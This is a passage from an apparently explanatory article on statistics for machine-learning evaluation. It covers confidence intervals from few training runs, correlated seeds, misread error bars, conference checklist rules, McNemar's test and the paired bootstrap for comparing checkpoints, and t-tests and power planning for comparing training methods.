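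When training is unstable, a correctly computed confidence interval from three runs can be so wide that it is almost useless. Huang's three fine-tuning runs on wine labels had a standard deviation of 5.62 points, which gives an interval of ±14 points around the mean.

The standard deviation has a confidence interval too. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, gives its limits as

s × √((k − 1) / χ²_high) and s × √((k − 1) / χ²_low),

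where the two χ² values cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiples of s below come from GraphPad:

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 s | 6.29 s |
| 5 | 0.60 s | 2.87 s |
| 10 | 0.69 s | 1.83 s |
| 100 | 0.88 s | 1.16 s |

For the five runs, s = 0.16 is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.09 to 0.45 points. If the researcher had stopped after the first three, s would have been 0.10 and the interval 0.05 to 0.63. A standard deviation of 0.02 over three runs therefore does not show that a method is unusually stable, since the true value could still be 0.13. Wightman and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.10 points over 100 seeds, which is accurate to within about 0.02.

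With so few runs, it makes sense to print all of them. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, prefers raw data to any summary when the aim is to show variability. Three accuracies take up hardly more space than a mean with its "±", and readers can calculate any summary they want from them. Readers can also see patterns that a summary hides. For example, "76.09 ± 0.15" doesn't show that two of DINO's three runs were only 0.01 points apart and the third was 0.26 points higher.

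If there are too many runs to list, it is useful to report the lowest and highest scores along with the standard deviation. The range involves no assumption about the distribution, but it means little unless the paper states the number of runs.

A symmetric interval can also include impossible values when accuracy is close to 100%. Runs of 99.1%, 99.5% and 99.7% have a mean of 99.43% and a 95% t-interval of ±0.76, which extends to 100.19%. Here again, it is better to report the individual runs.

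### When more seeds stop helping

Dividing by √k is justified only if the runs are independent. In practice they often share the same hyperparameters, data split or pretrained checkpoint, and averaging does not remove an error common to all the runs.

Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the mean in this situation as

Var(mean) = Var/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · Var.

Var is the variance of a single result, and ρ is the average correlation between two runs. Both are defined over repetitions of the whole experiment, each with a fresh choice of whatever the runs share. When ρ = 0, the formula reduces to the square of the usual standard error. When ρ is positive, the first term disappears as k grows but the second approaches ρ · Var, so even an unlimited number of correlated runs gives a mean with the same variance as the mean of 1/ρ independent runs.

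Suppose the five example runs were all fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint. Suppose also that repeating the pretraining would shift all five together, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, the same as the spread among the runs. The variance of a single result is then 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05, and half of it comes from the shared checkpoint, so ρ = 0.5.

| Fine-tuning runs | s / √k | Actual standard error |
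|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.173 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| 20 | 0.035 | 0.162 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.159 |

Going from five runs to 100 reduces the actual standard error by less than a tenth but the reported one by more than three quarters. The extra runs therefore mostly make the estimate look more precise than it is. Two pretraining runs with one fine-tuning run each would have estimated the method's mean just as well.

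A test by Bouthillier and colleagues suggests that such losses are realistic. Their reference procedure ran a new hyperparameter search for every result. They compared it with cheaper procedures that searched once and then trained up to 100 times, and asked how many reference results the cheap average was worth:

| What varied after the single search | Worth at most this many reference results |
|---|---|
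| Initial weights only | About 2, in the most favourable task |
| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except the hyperparameters | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

The last procedure takes no longer than the first, so there is little reason to hold the data order or augmentation fixed. Producing 100 results took 21 hours with a single search and 1,070 hours with a separate search for each result.

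In Jordan's results, by contrast, varying only the initial weights produced almost the full spread (0.158 of 0.160 points), which implies a correlation of only about 0.02 between runs that share a data order and augmentation. The results probably differ because long training scrambles the effect of a shared data order, while a shared learning rate or data split still influences the final result.

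Whether the correlation matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only that fine-tuning *this checkpoint* gives a mean accuracy of 76.20%, 0.07 is the correct standard error. If the claim is about the pretraining method, k must be the number of pretraining runs. With three pretraining runs and five probes on each, the researcher should average the five probes for each run and then calculate the standard error from the three averages, with k = 3. Motulsky asks authors to explain exactly what they counted, for much the same reason.

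### Two misreadings of error bars

Charts show the number after the "±" as an error bar, and readers tend to compare two methods by checking whether their bars overlap. This check gives the wrong answer in two common cases.

A gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the true means are equal. What matters for this is the standard error of the gap, which for independent means is

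SE_gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

If both means have the same standard error, SE_gap is √2, or about 1.41, times that value. The factor is less than 2 because the two errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions at the same time.

Let method A be the five runs above, and let its rivals B and C also have five independent runs each with the same standard deviation. The standard error of the gap is then 0.10 points, and the gap has to exceed 0.23 to be significant. (A later section explains the test.)

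| | Mean (%) | Mean ± 1 SE | 95% t-interval | Gap to A | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.20 | 76.13 to 76.27 | 76.00 to 76.40 | | |
| B | 76.36 | 76.29 to 76.43 | 76.16 to 76.56 | 0.16 | No (p = 0.15) |
| C | 76.45 | 76.38 to 76.52 | 76.25 to 76.65 | 0.25 | Yes (p = 0.04) |

The one-standard-error bars of A and B do not overlap, but chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as theirs about 15% of the time. The gap between A and C is significant even though their 95% intervals overlap by 0.15 points.

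Two inferences from overlap are valid when the groups are independent and about equal in size, as GraphPad explains. If bars of one standard error overlap, the difference between the means is not significant. If 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant. Many published differences fall between these two cases. For means based on at least ten measurements each, *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives the rule that the means must be about three standard errors apart to differ significantly. With five runs each, they must be 3.3 standard errors apart.

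Even published researchers misread error bars. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) surveyed published authors in psychology, neuroscience and medicine, asking them to move two means until the difference between them was just significant. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions about error bars and did not properly distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists judged two methods equivalent because their 95% error bars overlapped, although the difference was significant.

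One remedy is to draw error bars whose overlap does indicate whether two means differ significantly. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found in simulations that checking whether 84% intervals overlap closely approximates a test at the 5% level, and Corotto, in *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, recommends intervals designed for this purpose. But readers who mistake an 84% interval for a 95% one will overestimate how precisely each mean is known. When comparing two methods, it is simpler to report the difference between their means with its own confidence interval.

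### The case for and against standard errors

Standard errors combine easily into the standard error of a gap, and readers who know k can turn them into any interval they like. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo objects to using them as error bars, arguing that people treat bars that do not overlap as near-certain evidence of a difference, although one standard error on each side covers the true value only about 68% of the time. Arawjo still wants developers to report standard errors, but with clearly labelled 95% intervals in the charts. In Arawjo's experience, most AI companies that print error bars use one standard error, often without a label.

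Arawjo's rule of thumb is to double a standard-error bar to approximate a 95% confidence interval. This works for benchmark scores based on many test items, but it gives much too narrow an interval for a few repeated training runs. A bar from five runs must be multiplied by 2.8, and a bar from three runs by 4.3.

Confidence intervals also shrink as runs accumulate, so they can make a method look more dependable than it is. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested this with an invented game in which players slide boulders across ice. A special boulder slid 104 metres on average and a standard one 100 metres, both with a standard deviation of about 15 metres, so the special boulder would win 57% of the time. Some of the roughly 2,400 participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two means, and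 others saw 95% ranges for individual slides. Those who saw confidence intervals overestimated the benefit more and offered more money for the special boulder.

Someone who will train a network only once needs the standard deviation, while a reader who wants to know whether a method is better on average needs the confidence interval. With three to five runs, a paper has room to report both, along with the result of each run. It then doesn't need to add the standard error, because readers can work it out themselves.

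### Conference rules and a complete caption

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper and rejects papers without one before review. Item 7 of the current version, from NeurIPS (2026), asks whether the paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors may answer "yes" if error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests accompany at least the experiments behind the main claims. They should also state:

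- which sources of variation the bars capture, such as initial weights or the split of the data;
- how they calculated the bars, and under which assumptions;
- whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.

Bars of one standard error are acceptable if the paper identifies them. Authors who have not checked that their errors are normally distributed should preferably label a bar of two standard errors "two-sigma" rather than "96% confidence interval". Even when the errors are normal, two standard errors from three runs cover the true mean only 82% of the time.

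Authors may answer "no" to item 7 if they justify it, and NeurIPS gives needing too much computation as an example of a proper justification. NeurIPS also does not explicitly ask in item 7 for the number of runs, which readers need to convert a standard deviation into a standard error. In 2021, the language-technology conference NAACL did ask for the exact number of training and evaluation runs in its *Reproducibility Checklist*.

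Some researchers think that the NeurIPS rules already go too far. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, accepts the single question in the 2021 checklist, about error bars over random seeds, because it helps to distinguish stable training from wildly variable training, but objects to the longer list of statistical demands that began to grow in 2023. *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) replies that statistics can give a false impression of rigour, but that without these demands nothing would keep claims in line with the evidence. It particularly criticises papers that don't make clear what their error bars represent, a problem that a better caption can fix without extra runs.

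For the five-run example, assuming that each run repeated the pretraining, a complete caption could read:

> Values are ImageNet-1k top-1 accuracy (%), given as mean ± standard deviation over five pretraining runs, each followed by one linear probe. The individual runs scored 76.0, 76.1, 76.2, 76.3 and 76.4. Initial weights, data order and augmentation varied between runs. All runs used the same hyperparameters, training images and test images, so the 95% t-interval for the mean, 76.00 to 76.40, does not include uncertainty from those choices.

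## Comparing two trained models on the same test images

When a claim is about two fixed checkpoints, the uncertainty is whether the gap between them on these test images would hold on other images of the same kind. Evaluating each model once is enough to estimate this uncertainty, called test-set sampling error.

### The standard error of one accuracy

Suppose that a model would classify a share p of all such images correctly. Score each test image 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. The score has mean p, and its variance is

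p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Accuracy is the average of n such scores. If the images are independent draws, averaging divides the variance by n, so

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Statisticians call this the binomial standard error, because the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. At 80% accuracy it gives:

| Test set | Images | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
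| ImageNet-1k validation | 50,000 | 0.18 | ±0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 0.40 | ±0.78 |
| Flowers-102 | 6,149 | 0.51 | ±1.00 |

The standard error shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a standard error of 0.22 points. The multiplier 1.96 is safe here because thousands of images give a precise estimate of the variance. It is too small when the variance is estimated from only three or five training runs.

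### Why it matters that both models saw the same images

In the invented table from the start, model A scores 80.3% on ImageNet and model B scores 80.0%. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.35 points, so the two intervals overlap by more than half their width. If we treat the accuracies as independent, the 0.3-point gap has a standard error of √(0.18² + 0.18²) = 0.25 points and a margin of ±0.50.

Both models were tested on the same 50,000 images. If the sample happens to contain many blurred photographs, both lose accuracy, and most of that loss cancels out of the gap between them. Comparing two separate intervals counts this shared sampling variation twice, as if each model had been tested on its own 50,000 images.

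The standard error of the gap has to come from the images themselves. Let b be the number of images that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. These b + c images are the discordant ones. Give each image a difference score d, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The gap is the average of these scores:

g = (b − c) / n.

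The square of d is 1 for a discordant image and 0 for any other, so its average is the share of discordant images, q = (b + c) / n. The variance of d is the average of d² minus the square of the average, or q − g². Dividing by n and taking the root gives

SE_paired = √((q − g²) / n) ≈ √(q / n).

The approximation is very good for models with close accuracies. With a gap of 0.3 percentage points, g² is 0.000009, which is negligible next to a q of 0.05 or more.

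If two models with 80% accuracy made their errors independently, q would be 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Putting that into the paired formula gives 0.25 points again. The unpaired calculation is therefore the special case in which knowing which images A gets wrong doesn't help predict which ones B gets wrong.

| Share of discordant images | Standard error of the gap (points) | 95% margin on 50,000 images (points) |
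|---|---|---|
| 32% (independent errors) | 0.25 | ±0.50 |
| 15% | 0.17 | ±0.34 |
| 5% | 0.10 | ±0.20 |

To get from ±0.50 to ±0.20 without pairing, a researcher would need 6.4 times as many images, or 320,000 for each model.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, published in 1947, asks whether the discordant images favour one model by more than chance would explain. If the two models are equally accurate in general, a discordant image is equally likely to favour either of them, like the toss of a fair coin. The procedure is:

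1. Run both models on the same images and record, for each image, whether each model is right.
2. Count b and c. The images on which both are right or both are wrong play no further part.
3. Calculate z = (b − c) / √(b + c).
4. Read the two-sided p-value from the normal distribution. It is below 0.05 if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The denominator is √(b + c) because each of the b + c tosses adds 1 or −1 to the difference b − c. If the coin is fair, each toss has a variance of 1, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(b + c).

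With few discordant images, the normal distribution is too rough and the exact binomial probability is better. For m = b + c tosses it is

p = 2 × P(at least max(b, c) heads in m fair tosses),

with 1 as the upper limit. If A wins eight discordant images and B wins two, the exact p-value is 0.11, but the z formula gives 0.06. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) switches to the exact form below 25 discordant images and otherwise uses a corrected statistic, (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), which it compares with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. In the example with ten images, the correction also gives 0.11. A computer can calculate the exact form for thousands of discordant images just as easily, so there is little reason to use anything else.

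The same gap can lead to different conclusions depending on how many images are discordant. Below, A leads B by 150 images in both cases:

| | Similar models | Less similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 38,825 | 36,325 |
| Only A right (b) | 1,325 | 3,825 |
| Only B right (c) | 1,175 | 3,675 |
| Both wrong | 8,675 | 6,175 |
| Discordant images | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Gap (points) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
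| 95% interval (points) | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.04 to 0.64 |
| z | 150 / 50.0 = 3.0 | 150 / 86.6 = 1.7 |
| p-value | 0.003 | 0.08 |

In both cases, a table would list accuracies of 80.3% and 80.0%, and an unpaired test would give p = 0.23. The unpaired test would therefore miss a fairly clear difference between the similar models.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. It treats the test set as a stand-in for the supply of images it came from, and draws new test sets from it:

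1. Make a list with one row per image, holding the results of both models.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the gap on the rows drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the gaps and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Both models' results for an image must stay in the same row. Resampling the models separately breaks the pairing and produces the wide unpaired interval.

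For plain accuracy on a large test set, the bootstrap gives almost the same interval as g ± 1.96 √(q / n). It is more useful for measures with no simple formula, such as macro F1. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) use it in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* for a measure of how similarly two classifiers err. They found that the bootstrap estimates come out too low when there are few images and accuracies are close to 0% or 100%, because many resamples then contain no errors or no correct answers for one classifier.

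McNemar's test gives a p-value, and the bootstrap complements it by showing how large the difference might be. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer on images of digestive diseases, reports both.

### Two small gaps on ImageNet

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, applied both methods to gaps of the size that many rankings depend on. Their classifier examines an image in up to four steps, choosing where to look and how far to zoom in at each one. The final version can also stop early. They ran it for all four steps and compared it with two simpler versions that cannot stop early, only one of which blurs the edges of some views.

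They saved the predictions of three fixed checkpoints on all 50,000 validation images, matched them image by image, drew 10,000 bootstrap samples and ran exact McNemar tests. The final version scored 82.048%, the version with blurring 82.188% and the version without blurring 82.260%.

| Final version compared with | Gap (points) | 95% bootstrap interval | McNemar p | p after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
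| Version with blurring | −0.14 | −0.332 to 0.056 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Version without blurring | −0.21 | −0.404 to −0.020 | 0.03 | 0.064 |

Holm's correction raises p-values to account for the number of comparisons, here two. The bootstrap intervals are not corrected, so the lower one excludes zero even though its corrected p-value is slightly above 0.05. That comparison would count as significant if it were the only one.

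Li and colleagues don't give the discordant counts for these comparisons, but they can be estimated from the p-values. A lead of 106 images gives an exact p-value of 0.0319 only if about 2,400 images, or 4.8% of the test set, are discordant. With that count, the paired formula gives an interval of −0.404 to −0.020 percentage points, the same as the bootstrap. An unpaired calculation would have had a margin of ±0.48 points, too wide to detect either gap.

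The models probably disagree so rarely because they share part of their training. Both simpler versions started from the same trained checkpoint, and the final version was trained further from the one with blurring.

Li and colleagues do report the counts for a smaller dataset, Stanford Cars. Adding the fine-detail module corrected the predictions for 379 of the 8,041 test images and introduced errors on 290, a gain of 1.11 percentage points. McNemar's test on those counts gives z = 3.4, so a gain this large would be very unlikely by chance. Adding the blurring corrected 328 predictions and introduced 290 errors. That gain of 0.47 points is larger than either ImageNet gap, but z is only 1.5 (p = 0.13) because the test set is much smaller.

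None of these tests accounts for how the checkpoints were chosen. Li and colleagues kept the epoch with the highest accuracy on the same public evaluation images they used for the tests. In their main evaluation on ImageNet, the version without blurring leads the final version by 0.16 points when each uses its best epoch, but trails by 1.05 points (80.896% against 81.946%) when each uses its last. A test on two fixed checkpoints applies only to those two, and here a different checkpoint from the same training run would have reversed the order.

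Both models also have to be evaluated with the same code. Li and colleagues' final version scored 82.124% in the main evaluation and 82.048% when they saved its predictions, a difference of 38 images for the same checkpoint. The gap by which it trailed the version without blurring grew from 0.16 to 0.21 points.

### How often two models disagree

The share of discordant images is the only unknown in the paired formula, so it helps to know typical values. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how often ImageNet classifiers are both right or both wrong. They used 66 models, from AlexNet to much newer networks, which makes 2,145 pairs. If two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ erred independently, their agreement would be

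e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂).

This averages 0.62 over the pairs. The observed average was 0.85, so 15% of images were discordant, compared with 38% under independence.

Some of that 15% only reflects differences in accuracy, since a model that leads by 20 points must be right on at least 20% of images that its rival gets wrong. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, separate the two parts. In terms of discordant images, their identity is

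q = gap + 2 × (share of images that only the weaker model gets right).

For the same 66 models, the share in brackets was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. The share tends to be larger when the two models have similar accuracies, so it may well be above 5% for such pairs. If the accuracies are equal, the 9% limit means at most 18% of images are discordant.

Even when two models are very unequal, the weaker one gets some images right that the stronger one gets wrong. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2023) compared 466 pairs of public ImageNet models. When one model was up to 20 points weaker than its partner, it was still the only one to get about 2% of the validation set right, or about 1,000 images.

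*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) has the most useful figures for models of similar accuracy. It compares a supervised ResNet-50 with other models that scored between 74% and 78% on ImageNet. The margins in the last column come from the paired formula.

| Compared with a supervised ResNet-50 | Discordant images (%) | 95% margin on 50,000 images (points) |
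|---|---|---|
| The same network, retrained from new initial weights | 8.5 | ±0.26 |
| EfficientNet-B0, supervised | 11.4 | ±0.30 |
| SimCLR, self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 12.8 | ±0.31 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 14.7 | ±0.34 |
| CLIP-S, trained on images with captions, linear classifier | 16.9 | ±0.36 |
| ALIGN, trained on images with captions, no ImageNet training | 23.0 | ±0.42 |

Two ResNet-50s trained in the same way disagree on 8.5% of images. The self-supervised model disagrees with the original ResNet-50 more often than the retrained copy does, but less often than a supervised vision transformer does. This suggests that changing the architecture can affect disagreement as much as changing the training objective. However, the comparison includes only one self-supervised model, which was also fine-tuned on all the ImageNet labels.

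*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) points the same way. Its measure is error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Error consistency is 0 when two models make independent errors and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same images. Consistency between self-supervised and supervised models was as high as consistency within each group, but Klein and colleagues show that the measure is noisy. Their simulated 95% intervals span about 0.2 for 400 images, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference between the groups.

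A published κ is useful because it converts directly into a share of discordant images. For two models with 80% accuracy, chance agreement is 68%, so

q = 0.32 × (1 − κ).

A κ of 0.5 gives q = 16% and a margin of ±0.35 points on ImageNet. Klein and colleagues also prove that, when two classifiers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement.

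The SimCLR comparison and the error-consistency result both predate DINOv2, so anyone comparing current self-supervised models should count the discordant images rather than reuse a number from 2020 or 2021.

### When only the accuracies are available

If both checkpoints are public, the best solution is to download them and run them on the same images. Otherwise, a reader can turn the question round and ask how similar the models would have to be for the gap to be significant. Setting the gap equal to 1.96 √(q / n) and solving for q gives

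q_max = n g² / 1.96².

| Gap on 50,000 images (points) | Significant only if fewer than this share of images are discordant (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 32.5 |

SynBY's 0.2-point lead over MoBY, from the first section, would be significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than 5.2% of images. Even retrained copies of one ResNet-50 disagreed on 8.5%, and two separately pretrained models are unlikely to be more alike than that, so the lead is probably within test-set noise. Rounding adds further doubt, because rounding accuracies to one decimal place can change the gap by up to 0.1 points, or 50 images, in either direction.

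The accuracies alone also set limits on q. It is smallest when the better model gets every image right that the weaker one does, and it then equals the gap in accuracy. For two models that are each right more than half the time, q is largest when they never fail on the same image, and it then equals the sum of their error rates. For accuracies of 80.3% and 80.0%, q lies between 0.3% and 39.7%. This range is too wide to show whether a small gap is significant, but at about 80% accuracy on 50,000 images, any gap above 0.56 points is significant however the errors overlap.

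Per-class accuracies usually limit the number of discordant images to a narrower range than overall accuracies do. If A gets 45 of a class's 50 images right and B gets 30, between 15 and 25 of those images are discordant. Adding up these ranges over all classes gives the range for the whole test set. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, calculate the limits class by class for one model tested on clean and altered images, and the same arithmetic works for two models.

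Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, used published accuracies to check a whole field. They calculated the probability that the second-ranked method in a paper was really as good as the first, given the reported results. Their procedure is:

1. Assume a value for the share of images that both methods get right.
2. Use it and the two accuracies to work out b and c.
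3. Draw many plausible pairs of true shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which describes the uncertainty in a set of proportions.
4. Count how often the second method comes out at least as good as the first.

With no prior preference for either method, the result is close to half the two-sided p-value. For the 150-image gap above, it would be about 0.1% with 2,500 discordant images and 4% with 7,500.

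Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability of a false claim in 43 classification papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. The probability was above 5% in 86% of the papers and above 30% in 58%. Among the classification papers that used a test set, the median test set had 500 images and the typical lead was one percentage point, or five images. The researchers estimate that confirming such a lead takes a test set at least eight times as large.

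The procedure's weak part is its assumed overlap, the share of images that both methods classify correctly. It uses 67%, the median for five architectures on 12 other medical tasks, or the nearest possible value when a paper's accuracies rule out 67%. Two methods with about 90% accuracy must both be right on at least 80% of images, so the procedure uses 80%, which assumes that they never fail on the same image. Real models share many errors, so this makes false claims look more likely than they are. For methods with accuracies below 67%, the adjustment errs in the other direction. But the percentages hardly changed when the upper or lower quartile of the overlap replaced the median, and with 500 images a one-point lead is weak evidence under any realistic overlap. At 80% accuracy, if exactly one model is right on 15% of the images, the lead's standard error is 1.7 points.

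A safer approach is to assume a value for κ, or for the share of discordant images, based on models of similar type and accuracy, and to repeat the calculation with a low and a high value. If the two values lead to different conclusions, the published numbers are not enough to answer the question.

### Releasing the predictions

Authors can avoid this guesswork by publishing each model's prediction for every test image. For ImageNet, a class number takes two bytes, so one model's predictions fit in 100 kilobytes, far less than the checkpoint. Later researchers can then run a paired test against the model without downloading or re-evaluating it, even if the weights are private.

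Researchers may lack the per-image results that McNemar's test needs, even for their own earlier work. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) compares two training pipelines on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. Both used the same test images, but McNemar's test was not possible because the earlier pipeline had recorded only overall scores, and nobody could reconstruct which images it had classified correctly.

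A useful file of predictions has one row per image, with the image's file name and the predicted class. Readers need the file names to match the two models' predictions, because evaluation programs may process images in different orders. They also need them to find duplicates, because programs that split the work between several graphics cards sometimes count a few images twice to fill the last batch. Recording the predicted class instead of only "right" or "wrong" lets other people score the same predictions against corrected labels such as ImageNet-ReaL.

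## Comparing two training methods over several seeds

A comparison of two training methods needs several runs of each. Two versions of the t-test can show whether the difference between the means is larger than the variation among runs would explain.

### Welch's t-test for independent runs

Suppose that method A has k_A runs with mean x̄_A and standard deviation s_A, and likewise for B. Welch's t-test divides the gap between the means by its standard error:

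t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/k_A + s_B²/k_B).

The value that t must exceed depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how well the runs determine the spread:

ν = (s_A²/k_A + s_B²/k_B)² / [ (s_A²/k_A)²/(k_A − 1) + (s_B²/k_B)²/(k_B − 1) ].

In the earlier example, methods A and C differed by 0.25 points after five runs each, with a standard error of 0.10, so t = 2.5. With equal spreads, ν is 5 + 5 − 2 = 8, and the difference is significant at the 5% level because t exceeds the threshold of 2.31.

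The older two-sample t-test assumes that both methods have the same true standard deviation. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, prefer Welch's version because that assumption rarely holds for two different algorithms. If A's standard deviation is 0.10 and B's is 0.30, five runs of each give ν = 4.9 degrees of freedom instead of 8, and the gap between their means has to reach 0.37 points to be significant.

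A significant result can still be a false positive. Colas and colleagues ran two reinforcement-learning algorithms with five seeds each, and Welch's test gave p = 0.031 even though the two algorithms perform equally well. At the 5% level, about one in 20 comparisons between equal methods gives a false positive.

The next table shows how large a gap between the methods can be detected with a given number of runs if each method has a standard deviation of 0.10 points, as supervised ResNet-50 does on ImageNet. The last column gives the true gap at which the test would give a significant result in 80% of experiments.

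| Runs per method | Smallest significant gap (points) | True gap detected 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

All the values scale with the standard deviation, so they double if it is 0.20. Those in the last column are larger because the observed gap varies around the true gap. A researcher who trains each method five times will miss a true improvement of 0.15 points about half the time.

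### Planning the number of runs

The probability that a test detects a true gap is its power. If both methods have standard deviation σ and k runs, the standard error of the gap is σ√(2/k). For 80% power, the true gap δ has to be about 2.80 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that four out of five experiments get that far. Solving δ = 2.80 σ√(2/k) for k gives

k ≈ 16σ² / δ².

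Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of runs. The formula treats σ as known, which makes it too optimistic when it recommends only a few runs:

| True gap, with σ = 0.10 (points) | Runs per method by the formula | Runs per method needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 4 |

In the last row, a test with two runs per method would detect the gap only about 40% of the time, because it has two degrees of freedom and t must exceed 4.30.

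Researchers also need a value for σ. A standard deviation estimated from three pilot runs is below the true value 63% of the time, and the formula squares σ, which magnifies the relative error. It is safer to plan with a value from a larger experiment on a similar setup, or with a deliberately high one.

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), which is not about image accuracy, shows how too few runs can hide a difference between methods. Its first comparison used five seeds per method and found no significant difference in one noisy environment. With 15 seeds, the new method beat every baseline (p < 0.002). A simulation based on the original five seeds, assuming that the baselines' worst results were 1.5 times as bad, estimated the power at 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with 15. The first experiment was therefore likely to give a non-significant result even if the method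 worked.

### When pairing the runs helps

Sometimes run i of method A has something in common with run i of method B, such as a data split or a pretrained checkpoint. The paired t-test uses the difference within each pair, dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ:

t = d̄ / (s_d / √k), with k − 1 degrees of freedom,

where d̄ and s_d are the mean and standard deviation of the differences. The variance of a difference is

σ_d² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

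where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. If the two spreads are equal, pairing multiplies the standard error of the gap by √(1 − ρ). It also halves the degrees of freedom, so t has to be larger. With few runs, pairing makes smaller gaps significant only if the correlation is fairly strong:

| Runs per method | t needed, unpaired | t needed, paired | Correlation at which pairing starts to help |
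|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 |

A shared seed alone creates little correlation between two image classifiers, because their training runs soon diverge. In other fields, a seed can control much more. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) studies an economic simulation in which the seed also determines the simulated world, so both policies face the same circumstances. It proves that pairing reduces the variance only if the two outcomes are positively correlated.

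The pretrained checkpoint that two methods share can have a large effect on their results. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds. They then trained each copy further on text with swapped gender pronouns to weaken its association of occupations with men or women. A measure of that association ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the copies before the extra training and from 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards. Although these ranges overlap, most individual copies improved, and the average reduction in a paired analysis was 0.162 (p = 0.001). A similar comparison for image classifiers would apply two fine-tuning recipes to the same set of pretrained backbones.

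Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing whenever there is doubt, since reusing the same splits and seeds takes no extra work. This is sensible advice for running the experiment, but Welch's test is better for the analysis when there are only three or five pairs and they share only a seed number. Researchers should choose between the paired test and Welch's test before seeing the results, because picking the smaller p-value afterwards raises the rate of false positives.

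With few pairs, a sign-flip test can check whether a result depends on the assumption of normality. If the methods are equally good and the differences are symmetric around zero, each dᵢ could just as well have had the opposite sign. The p-value is the fraction of all 2ᵏ sign combinations that give a mean difference at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five pairs have only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 ≈ 0.06, and the test cannot reach the 5% level. With ten pairs, the minimum is about 0.002.

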